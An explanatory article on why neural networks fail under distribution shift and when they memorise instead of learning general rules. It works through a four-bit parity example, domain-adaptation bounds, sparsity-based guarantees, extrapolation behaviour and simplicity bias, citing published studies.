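# Why neural networks fail on data unlike their training data, and when they memorise instead of learning a general algorithm

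## Test scores, changed data, and the difference between storing answers and computing them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples, and people then use the network on inputs that were not among those examples. Networks often do well on new inputs that resemble their training data and badly on inputs that differ from it. For example, a classifier may correctly name the objects in nearly all its test photographs and then fail on the same objects in fog. This happens partly because training examples rarely determine which function the network should compute. A function that stores the answers, a rule that happens to hold in the examples, and the procedure that defines the task all fit the examples. They may score similarly on ordinary test data and very differently on changed data.

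### What a held-out test promises

A network with its current weights computes a function f. For an input x, the network's prediction is f(x) and the right answer is y. A loss function gives worse predictions larger numbers. The simplest, the zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but training uses smoother losses because gradient descent needs slopes. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average loss on the training examples. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual variant, uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

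The user of a network cares about its average loss over every case it could meet, weighted by how often each case occurs. Let P be the probability distribution of the pairs (x, y). The risk of f under P is R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the expected loss on a random pair from P. With the zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, since nobody has all of P, but a held-out set (examples from P that training did not use) gives an estimate. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of this estimate. The probability that the error rate on N independent examples differs from the true error rate by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). For 10,000 held-out examples and a difference of two percentage points, the bound is 2·exp(−8), or about 0.07%.

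The inequality holds only if the test examples come from P and the classifier does not depend on them, which is why accuracy on the training set does not count. If a network will only ever be used on data from P, a good held-out score is close to a guarantee of good accuracy, however the network arrives at its answers.

### When the data change

When the network is applied to data from a different distribution, Q, its risk is R(f, Q). A test on examples from P does not bound this risk. Researchers classify differences between P and Q by which part of the distribution has changed.

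Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from P(x) to Q(x), but the right answer for each input, given by P(y | x), stays the same. For example, an app trained to name trees from summer photographs may be used in January, when the branches are bare. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the distribution of inputs that go with each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. A symptom checker built in July may be used in a winter when ten times as many patients have flu, with the same fever and cough as before. Under concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input has a different right answer. For example, a flat of the same size on the same street sells for a different price ten years later. Real changes often combine all three.

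Under concept shift, a predictor that was perfect on P can fail on Q, and only new data or outside knowledge will fix it. Under covariate shift, if each input has one right answer, the same function is right under both P and Q, so a network that fails has learned some other function. In the extreme case, Q's inputs lie outside the support of P, meaning that P gives them zero probability. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies this case for functions of bits, where one can list every possibility.

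### The parity of four bits

A task with sixteen possible inputs is enough to show the difficulty. Each input is a string of four bits, and the answer is its parity, which is "even" if the string contains an even number of ones and "odd" otherwise. P is uniform over the eight strings that begin with 0, and the training set contains all eight. Four of them are even (0000, 0011, 0101, 0110) and four are odd (0001, 0010, 0100, 0111). Q is uniform over the eight strings that begin with 1. The parity rule is the same under P and Q, so this is covariate shift.

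Three predictors fit the training set without an error. *Full parity* counts the ones in all four bits. *Last-three parity* counts the ones in the last three bits and makes no use of the first. The *lookup table* holds the eight training strings with their answers and returns "even" for anything else. Under Q they give these answers:

| String | Right answer | Full parity | Last-three parity | Lookup table |
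|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | odd | odd | even | even |
| 1001 | even | even | odd | even |
| 1010 | even | even | odd | even |
| 1011 | odd | odd | even | even |
| 1100 | even | even | odd | even |
| 1101 | odd | odd | even | even |
| 1110 | odd | odd | even | even |
| 1111 | even | even | odd | even |
| **Score** | | **100%** | **0%** | **50%** |

Last-three parity is wrong every time because it does not read the leading 1, which flips the parity. The lookup table has no entries for the new strings, and it scores 50% because half of them are even. So a rule that captures a real pattern in the training data can do worse on new data than a table that captures no pattern.

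The training data give no reason to choose any of the three over the others. There are eight unseen strings with two possible answers each, so 2⁸ = 256 functions agree with every training example. Under Q, one of them scores 100%, one scores 0%, 70 score 50%, and the average over all 256 is 50%. More data from P would only repeat the same eight strings. The learner's architecture, starting weights and training procedure must therefore determine which function it learns. Researchers call this the inductive bias.

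A held-out test can distinguish the lookup table from the two parity rules. If we remove 0111 from the training set and test on it, the table now wrongly returns "even", while both parity rules still return "odd". But no held-out example from P can distinguish last-three parity from full parity, because the two rules agree on every string that P can produce.

The same point holds for longer strings. Abbe and colleagues write bits as +1 and −1, with +1 standing for 0, so the parity of four bits is the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. If x₁ is +1 throughout training, then 1 − x₁ is zero on every training example, and f(x) + (1 − x₁)Δ(x) fits the training data exactly as well as f(x) for any function Δ. If f is the parity of all four bits, setting Δ = x₂x₃x₄ gives the parity of the last three.

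In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) examined which of these functions real training reaches by freezing one input bit during training and letting it vary in the test. In their main task, three pointer bits select a window of other bits, and the answer is the majority vote inside the window. They tried a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain stack of fully connected layers) and a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Both made about the error that results from leaving the frozen bit out of the function. Another architecture, MLP-Mixer, showed the same tendency more weakly.

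The 2023 paper attributes this to a bias in training. Among the functions that fit the training data, training tends towards the one whose terms multiply together the fewest bits. The product x₂x₃x₄ has fewer factors than x₁x₂x₃x₄, so a learner with this bias would end at last-three parity, the predictor that scores 0%. The bias is not universal. In an experiment in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), five input bits never varied during training, but the Transformer still learned the logical AND of all the bits, apparently because that function is easier for it to represent.

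### Three words for three kinds of solution

A general algorithm, such as full parity, is a procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input of the task, seen or unseen. A shortcut is a feature or rule that predicts the label in the training distribution but not after the shift of interest. Last-three parity, for example, is correct on every string that begins with 0, so it is a shortcut only relative to Q. Memorisation means fitting a training example in a way that depends on having seen that example and does not follow from a pattern shared with others. Deleting a training example tests for memorisation directly, and the table's answer changed when 0111 was deleted.

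### Networks can fit random labels

Deep networks can memorise on a very large scale. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random class to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A dog might now be labelled "aeroplane", and nothing a network could learn from these labels would help it classify a new picture. The researchers did not change the networks, the optimiser or its settings.

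| Network, without explicit regularisation | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test photographs. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods against overfitting, lowered the share of random labels fitted only to 91.18%. With weight decay on, however, the small AlexNet failed to fit the random CIFAR10 labels.

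Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, which puts them in order, and places the hinge of one ReLU unit (zero up to a threshold, then rising) just before each input. Each unit affects only the inputs beyond its hinge, so one can set the first output, then the second, and so on, without changing the earlier ones. For the CIFAR10 experiment, n is 50,000 and d is 2,352, so about 102,000 weights are enough. The networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

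This was a problem for the theory of the time. Classical bounds limit the gap between training and test error by the richness of the set of functions that a model can express. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of richness, is based on how well the set can fit random labels. For these networks it is near its maximum, which makes the bound trivial. The 2026 essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the bounds as still true but looser than they could be. But the same network with the same optimiser had a small gap on true labels and an enormous one on random labels, so any explanation of the difference has to take into account the data as well as the network.

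### Patterns before noise

Networks that can memorise everything do not necessarily do so on real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real and random data, using CIFAR10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. In one experiment, they trained an MLP 100 times from random starts, each time for a single pass through the data. The network classified many real images correctly in nearly every run or in almost none. When noise replaced the images, the success rate varied between examples about as much as would be expected by chance. This is probably because easy real examples share patterns with many others, whereas a network has to fit each noise image more or less separately.

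In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training set. When they corrupted the labels, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the false labels. The boundaries between predicted classes became more complex over the same period. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) offers an explanation. Each step of gradient descent adds up the contributions of many examples. Examples that share a pattern push the weights the same way, while mislabelled ones push in conflicting directions and partly cancel, so the network learns the pattern first. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could hold back the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data, which qualifies the previous year's conclusion about regularisation.

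The later survey still treats this order as well established, though in some small arithmetic tasks networks fit the training set long before they learn the general rule, an effect known as grokking. The finding is less reassuring for changed data, because a bias towards patterns over noise does not favour full parity over last-three parity, which is also a pattern shared by all eight training strings.

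### Between storing and computing

Arpit and colleagues name nearest-neighbour classification as the model case of memorisation. It keeps every training example and gives a new input the label of the most similar one. In the four-bit task, the training string nearest to any string starting with 1 is the same string with the first bit set to 0, so 1000 gets the label of 0000. That label is the parity of the last three bits. Nearest-neighbour classification and last-three parity therefore agree on all sixteen strings, and both score 0% under Q. Testing the finished predictors' outputs can't distinguish the stored list from the computed rule, but removing a training example can. Without 0111, the nearest training strings to it are 0011, 0101 and 0110, which are all even, so nearest-neighbour classification labels 0111 incorrectly, while last-three parity still labels it correctly.

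Partial rules, or heuristics, lie between memorisation and general algorithms. Suppose a predictor counts the ones in strings that have at most two (zero is even, one is odd, two is even) and uses last-three parity for the rest. It is right on the whole training set. Under Q it gets 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1100 right and the other four strings wrong. It therefore scores 50%, the same as the lookup table, although it contains a good part of the true rule. Adding count rules for three and four ones would complete it for this task. No finite list of such rules would be enough for strings of unlimited length, and whether gradient descent can find the parity rule for long strings at all is a separate problem.

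One network can also store the answers for some examples and compute them for others, so memorisation should be judged one example at a time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks fitted every false label and still classified new images better than chance. Test error rose steadily as the share of false labels grew.

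## What happens on inputs the training data does not cover

In the four-bit task, 256 functions fit every training example, and the data gave no basis for choosing among them. Most real tasks are less extreme because new inputs usually resemble old ones in some respects. Learning theory gives conditions under which this resemblance guarantees low error on the new distribution. When those conditions fail, the outcome depends on how the particular kind of network extrapolates, and researchers have found some regularities in how networks do so.

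### A bound on the error after a shift

Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, as before. Let H be the set of functions that the learner can end up with, which researchers call the hypothesis class. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every function h in H satisfies

R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ

where the risk R is the error rate.

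R(h, P) is the error on the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates. λ is the smallest value of R(g, P) + R(g, Q) over all functions g in H. If λ is large, no function in H does well on both distributions, and there is little hope of finding a good one for Q with labels from P alone. The middle term contains the HΔH-divergence, d(P, Q). Any two functions in H disagree with some frequency under P and some frequency under Q, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those frequencies over all pairs of functions in H.

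To prove the bound, let g be the best joint predictor. Under Q, h can only be wrong where g is wrong or where h and g disagree, so R(h, Q) is at most R(g, Q) plus their rate of disagreement under Q. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under P by at most ½·d(P, Q). Under P, they can only disagree where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R(h, P) + R(g, P). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

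Suppose H contains only full parity and last-three parity. They never disagree under P and always disagree under Q, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound allows any error up to 100%. No tighter bound is possible for this H, because last-three parity makes no errors under P and gets every string wrong under Q. Now suppose H contains only full parity and its opposite, which returns "odd" wherever full parity returns "even". They disagree on every string under both distributions. The divergence and λ are both 0, and one training example is enough to guarantee no errors on strings that begin with 1. P and Q are the same in both cases, so the guarantee comes entirely from the choice of H.

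A user can estimate the divergence without labels from Q by training a classifier to tell whether an input came from P or Q. The more mistakes the best such classifier makes, the smaller the divergence. λ depends on labels from Q, so the user has to assume it is small.

Estimating the divergence from m inputs of each kind adds a term to the bound, 4·√((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m). Here δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in H can label in every possible way. With v = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this term is about 0.57. If a class of networks can fit any labels on the whole sample, its VC dimension is at least the sample size, so the term exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. For deep learning, the inequality is more useful for explaining failures than for calculating an error rate.

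### Reweighting the training examples

A common remedy for covariate shift is to make some training examples count more than others. If an input is twice as frequent under Q as under P, an error on it should count double. Write p(x) and q(x) for the two probabilities of an input x. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by q(x)/p(x), so the expected loss becomes

Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ q(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

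which is the risk under Q. But p(x) cancels only where it is not zero. An input with p(x) = 0 never appears in training, so there is no example to multiply, however large q(x) is. In the four-bit task this removes everything. The eight training strings have q(x) = 0 and receive a weight of zero, while the eight new strings have no examples. The weighted training loss is therefore zero for every function, including one that returns "odd" for all sixteen strings.

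Weighting also works poorly when p(x) is very small. Suppose one training string in 1,000 begins with 1, and all eight such strings are equally likely. Each of them then has a weight of 1,000. A training set of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, and if it contains just one, that example alone determines the weighted loss. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, also object that weighting needs unrealistically large samples to reduce its variance.

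### Why no algorithm can close the gap

It might seem that a cleverer algorithm could make up for the missing labels by studying unlabelled inputs from Q. Ben-David and colleagues considered every algorithm that receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. They examined three common assumptions:

- The two input distributions are similar, in the sense of a small HΔH-divergence.
- Some function in H has a low error on both distributions.
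- Each input has the same right answer under both distributions, which is covariate shift.

They proved that covariate shift together with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success, whatever the algorithm.

In their example of covariate shift with similar inputs, equally spaced training points and new points alternate along a line. All training points have the label 0 and all new points have the label 1. H consists of threshold functions, which return 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. With six points of each kind, any threshold that fits the training points gets at least five of the six new points wrong. The divergence is still small, because two thresholds disagree only on the interval between their cut-offs, and the numbers of training and new points in any interval differ by at most one. The divergence shrinks as the number of points grows. Covariate shift holds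 trivially because no point occurs under both distributions, so none can have two different labels.

This is more realistic than it looks. When the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples, so any labels are consistent with covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues also note that giving every point a tiny probability under both distributions would not change their examples. Formal overlap between the supports therefore helps little unless the samples are large enough to contain the overlapping inputs.

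The four-bit task shows why the other pair of assumptions is not enough. Suppose H contains full parity and last-three parity, and one of them is the true rule. Then λ is 0 and covariate shift holds. An algorithm receives the same labelled and unlabelled strings whichever rule is true, so it has to treat both cases alike. Any answer it gives for a new string is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Its error rates in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

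This result also applies to reweighting the training inputs to match the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues describe tasks that no learner could tell apart using its training data, where reweighting greatly reduces the error on one task and greatly increases it on another.

### Sparse rules and Goodman's "grue"

Many changes in the input do no harm, so these results may seem too pessimistic. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every photograph used to train a classifier of cats and dogs. Few people would expect the classifier to swap its answers when that pixel is yellow. But a rule that swaps them fits the training data perfectly and is almost as easy for a network to represent as a rule that ignores the pixel. If H contains both rules, the HΔH-divergence is at its maximum. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this example to argue that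 practical problems almost never meet the condition of a small divergence, and they propose a different condition.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1946. If "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, every green emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "emeralds are green". Goodman argued that which word is more complicated depends on the language, so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would have to define "green" as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter, so for them "green" would be the complicated word.

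Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world is divided into n distinct features, such as the date and the kind of stone, and that a learner should prefer rules that depend on few of them. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k features. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" is 1-sparse because it depends only on the kind of stone. The grue version also depends on the date, so it is not 1-sparse, and under these assumptions a learner should prefer the first rule.

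Let f be the true rule and h the learned one, both k-sparse, and let A be the set of features that at least one of them uses. The theorem requires the features in A to have the same joint distribution under P and Q. The other features may change in any way, even to values that never occurred in training. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, (v + k·log n)/ε training examples are enough, where v is the VC dimension of the rules on k features. With high probability, every k-sparse rule that fits those examples has an error of at most ε under every such Q. The bound carries over from P to Q because whether h and f agree on an input depends only on the features in A, so their rate of agreement is the same under both distributions.

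Not knowing in advance which features matter adds only the k·log n term to the number of examples needed. This term is small, and going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it. The condition also has a looser form: counting only the features in A, anything with probability at least ε under Q has at least r times that probability under P. The number of examples then grows by a factor of about 1/r. If one in a thousand training strings begins with 1 and every new string does, r is 1/1,000.

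The condition has to cover the features the learned rule uses as well as those the true rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues give an example where the condition fails. Let the true rule be f = x₁, and let x₂ be 0 throughout training and 1 afterwards. The rule h = x₁ XOR x₂, which reverses x₁ whenever x₂ is 1, fits every training example but is wrong on every new input, even though x₁ has the same distribution as before. The guarantee is therefore useful only to the extent that the user knows which features the network relies on.

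In the four-bit task, a learner that picks the sparsest rule gets it wrong, because last-three parity uses three features and full parity, the true rule, uses four. The theorem does not apply, because the true rule uses the first bit, which never varies under P and has a different value under Q, so the overlap condition fails. If last-three parity were the true rule, the same learner would be right and the theorem would apply.

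Aaronson and colleagues tested whether sparsity matters on real data by predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used 2024 census survey data for people in the 30 most common occupations, training on California (81,451 people) and testing on Texas (58,797). The model was logistic regression, a linear classifier, with an L1 penalty that sets many of its weights to exactly zero. Changing the penalty's strength changed how many of the 711 input columns the model used. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

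| Columns used (mean of five runs) | Balanced accuracy, held-out Californians | Balanced accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns used rises from 102 to 702, the score on Californian data hardly changes, while the score on Texan data falls by more than nine percentage points. The models that used more columns also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. The researchers describe this as an association, since they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which ones the true rule uses. The models were also not neural networks.

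There are two larger gaps between the theorem and deep learning. One is that a network's first layer usually mixes its inputs, so a rule that is sparse in pixels need not be sparse in what later layers receive. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the result to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs. The result then no longer depends on one particular set of coordinates, but Goodman's objection still applies, because a date on which colours swap is not a weighted sum. The other gap is that the theorem covers every sparse rule that fits the data but does not show that training finds one. Aaronson and colleagues leave algorithms for finding such a rule as an open problem.

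### Straight lines and constant guesses

A ReLU unit is linear on either side of its threshold, so a plain network of ReLU units computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Any ray leading away from the data eventually stays within one piece, and from there the output changes at a constant rate along the ray.

Far enough out along any ray, a ReLU network's output is a straight line, but the architecture alone does not determine how far out this begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss approach a straight line along every ray, in a regime where the weights stay close to their starting values. Straight-line extrapolation is right only if the target is also linear outside the training range. For example, if a network fits y = x² for x between −3 and 3 and continues beyond 3 in a straight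 line with a slope of 6, it predicts 9 + 6·7 = 51 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100.

In a classifier, the same behaviour produces confident mistakes. The network calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If two scores rise along a ray at different rates, the gap between them grows without limit and the probability of the leading class approaches 100%, however little the input resembles the training data.

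Kang, Setlur and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2024). As inputs such as photographs moved further from the training distribution, the predictions often drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the single prediction that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if it were used for every input. With squared loss, that is the mean of the training answers. With the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class, so a network trained on nine healthy scans for every diseased one would drift towards predicting a 90% chance of healthy.

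The two findings concern different kinds of change. Moving along a ray makes the input larger, and the activity inside a ReLU network grows with it. Blurring a photograph or redrawing it as a sketch leaves the pixel values in their usual range but may remove the patterns that the network's units respond to. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the activity below it and adds a bias, an offset that is set in training and is the same for every input. As that activity shrinks, the bias accounts for more of the output.

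The drift is only a tendency, because an unfamiliar input can still contain familiar patterns. For example, 1011 ends in the same three bits as the training string 0011. A network that has learned to compute the parity of only the last three bits will give the same answer for both strings with the same confidence, though that answer is wrong for 1011.

### The lowest-degree polynomial that fits

Abbe and colleagues find that when the inputs are made of bits, a network tends to reach the minimum-degree interpolator. Of all the functions that fit the training data, this is the only one with the lowest degree profile. Every function of bits coded as +1 and −1 can be written as a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient. For example, the majority of three votes is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The degree of a product is the number of bits in it. A function's degree profile lists the sum of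 the squared coefficients for each degree, from the highest degree to the lowest. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller total at the highest degree where they differ.

In the majority example, suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The minimum-degree interpolator is then ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃), which contains no product of three bits. It is correct on all the training votes. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, the true majority is −1 whatever voter 3 does, but the interpolator gives +1 if voter 3 votes +1 and −3 if voter 3 votes −1.

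In this coding, x₁ is +1 in every training string of the four-bit task, so the training answers equal x₂x₃x₄. These are the degree profiles of the three predictors:

| Predictor | Degree 4 | Degree 3 | Degree 2 | Degree 1 | Degree 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity, x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup table | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Last-three parity, x₂x₃x₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Last-three parity has the lowest profile of all 256 functions that fit the training data. Removing x₁ from any product that contains it lowers the degree without changing any training answer, and doing this throughout leaves only x₂x₃x₄, with a coefficient of 1. A learner with this bias therefore reaches the only one of the 256 functions that scores 0% on the unseen half.

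How strongly a network has this bias depends on its design. Abbe and colleagues proved the bias for two kinds of linear network, and for random features models, in which only the last layer learns, when the target depends on a few bits of a long input. For Transformers in which every position can attend to every other, the evidence is experimental. Very large learning rates and some other architectures can weaken the bias. It may also be weaker when the target depends on many bits or when each position of a Transformer can only attend to earlier ones. The proofs do not cover the four-bit task, because it has no irrelevant bits, so 0% is a prediction by analogy.

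An assumption about the task can counteract the bias. Parity does not depend on the order of the bits. If a learner considers only functions with this property, the answer for 1000 must match the answer for 0001, which is in the training set. The same reasoning determines the answer for every new string except 1111, the only one with four ones. Two of the 256 functions remain, and the worse of them scores 87.5% on the unseen half. Abbe and colleagues report some preliminary success with a training penalty that encourages this kind of symmetry.

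### Recovering a rule from its consequences

Some researchers think neural networks can only interpolate, meaning they predict each new case from its similarity to training examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested this claim on a task where similarity leads to the wrong answer.

The task is to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the main experiment, a cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, which is 1 if the three contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. Gray withheld one entry by computing the training loss only at positions where that entry's pattern did not occur.

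Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, whose correct answer is 1. The three most similar patterns, 011, 101 and 110, all have the answer 0, because changing one bit changes the parity. A vote among these three therefore gives the wrong answer, as does a vote among all seven remaining patterns, by four to three. Kernel methods take a vote among all training examples, with weights that fall with distance. If a pattern that differs in j bits has weight rʲ, with r between 0 and 1, the net vote for the correct answer is −3r + 3r² − r³ = (1 − r)³ − 1, which is always negative. Gray proved similar results for Gaussian processes and for forests of decision trees. All of these methods score 0%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

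Two-layer transformers often did much better. Gray trained them to predict four successive steps from random rows of 101 cells, and counted a run as a success if the network predicted at least 70% of the withheld positions correctly. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on the same two patterns. Gray then trained again on the other six patterns for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded on four of these patterns, while three of ten succeeded on one of the remaining patterns and four of ten on the other. An analysis of the outputs and layers of two networks that reached 100% found that they computed the XOR of the three cells.

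The withheld answer could be recovered because it affects later values that count in the loss. For example, five cells might start as 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The middle cell has the pattern 111, so the loss leaves out its next value, which should be 1. The cells on either side of it both become 0. At the second step, the middle cell should then have the pattern 010, which is not withheld, so its next value of 1 counts in the loss. If the network wrongly predicted 0 at the first step, its own predictions give the pattern 000 instead, and it makes an error that training can correct. An equation solver confirmed that one step never determines the withheld outputs but two steps always do, with about 31 equations for every 12.5 unknowns.

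The training signal from a later error also has to reach the earlier prediction that caused it. Gray tested this on a more complicated rule that looks at five cells, with 8 of its 32 patterns withheld. When the network passed its predicted probabilities from each step to the next, so that gradients could flow through them, it got 96.7% of the withheld positions right. When it rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 first and used an approximate gradient, this fell to 65.5%. Networks that predicted only one step scored 63.1%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. However, some runs on another three-cell rule succeeded despite rounding.

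Even in the successful runs, the network seems to have relied on similarity first. With the XOR rule, accuracy on the withheld positions stayed near 0% until the network was right on about 85% of the others, and then rose sharply. On a yes-or-no question, accuracy near 0% means the network consistently gave the wrong answer, which is also the answer that the withheld positions' nearest neighbours would suggest.

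The experiment is good evidence against the claim that transformers can only predict by similarity, but it does not show that they can find a rule about which the training data contain no information. The proofs of 0% accuracy apply to methods that have only the seven remaining table entries, whereas the transformer also had the later steps. Gray gave a random forest the initial row and the visible cells of all four steps, and it got less than 1% of the withheld positions right. But the forest had to predict each step directly from the initial row, while the transformer applied the same function repeatedly, which links the withheld entry to its consequences in later steps. In the four-bit task, nothing in the training data depends on the answer for 1000, so no learner could recover it this way.

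Gray does not claim that large language models do the same thing in practice, and the networks and tasks were small and artificial. A second experiment used ordinary next-token training on chains of two operations on whole numbers, such as XOR followed by OR. Seven operations gave 49 ordered pairs, and each network trained on 48 of them. Transformers averaged 41.8% accuracy on the missing pair across all 49 choices of missing pair, compared with 4.3% for a kernel method and 0% for nearest neighbours. Because each operation in the missing pair also appeared in other pairs, Gray could use a simpler method that estimated a truth table for each operation from the training chains and then combined the tables. On the seven missing pairs where Gray tried it, this method scored at least 99% on each, while the transformers scored between about 12% and 73%.

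## Why training picks easy features that later stop working

Photographs of cows usually show grass, and photographs of camels usually show sand. A classifier can tell the two apart by the animal or by the background, and gradient descent tends to settle on whichever is easier to learn. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It helps when the easier feature is reliable, but a network that relies on a shortcut such as the background fails on a cow on a beach, even though it could have learned to recognise the animal from the same training photographs.

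### A worked example with two features

The set-up below simplifies one from *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024). The calculations are illustrative, not experimental results.

Let the label be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The reliable feature, the animal's shape, has the same value as the label. The shortcut, the background, is +5 for grass and −5 for sand. For now, every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand. The classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability.

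At each step, a feature's weight grows by the learning rate times the size of the feature times the error, which here means the probability given to the wrong answer. The background's weight therefore grows five times as fast as the shape's. Since the background is also five times as large, it contributes 25 times as much to the score. With both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.001, training goes as follows:

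| Steps | Error | Weight of background | Weight of shape | Weight of shape if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 1.07 | 0.21 | 2.18 |

In the first 100 steps, the shape's weight grows almost as fast as it would without the background. Then the error shrinks because the background already gives the right answers, so both weights nearly stop growing. After 10,000 steps, the shape's weight is a tenth of what it would have been without the background. This effect is called gradient starvation.

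For a picture of a cow on sand, the shape adds 0.21 to this classifier's score and the background subtracts 5.33, so the classifier labels the cow a camel with more than 99% confidence. On a plain grey background, which has a value of 0, it would label the cow correctly, but with only 55% confidence.

Suppose instead that one training picture in ten is an exception, such as a cow on sand. At the first step, the push on the background's weight is still four times the push on the shape's, but the background can no longer remove all of the error. Its weight grows until the classifier is about 90% confident on ordinary pictures, and then the exceptions push that weight back down. The shape's weight keeps growing because the shape helps with both kinds of picture. The classifier starts to get the exceptions right after about 10,000 steps, so in a model with so few weights, a shortcut that sometimes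 fails delays learning the reliable feature but doesn't prevent it.

### Evidence from trained networks

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the case in which both features always predict the label. One of their datasets joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Each digit always came with the same kind of vehicle, so either half of the image was enough to predict the label. After training, shuffling only the digits among the test images reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, while shuffling only the vehicles made almost no difference.

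They also built synthetic data in which a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes, while other coordinates need several thresholds. Here too, networks relied almost entirely on the simplest coordinate, although they could learn the harder ones when nothing easier was available. Averaging the predictions of several networks did not reliably help, because they all tended to use the same feature. These are extreme cases, because real features rarely predict the label perfectly.

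*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to detect tumours in images of prostate tissue. Some networks received ordinary colour images of stained tissue, and others received infrared images of the same sections, with ten channels recording chemical properties. On patients held out from training, the networks scored 83.9% with stained images and 76.4% with infrared. The infrared images contained the information needed to do better, because a classifier scored 83.2% when trained on artificial stained images that another network had generated from them.

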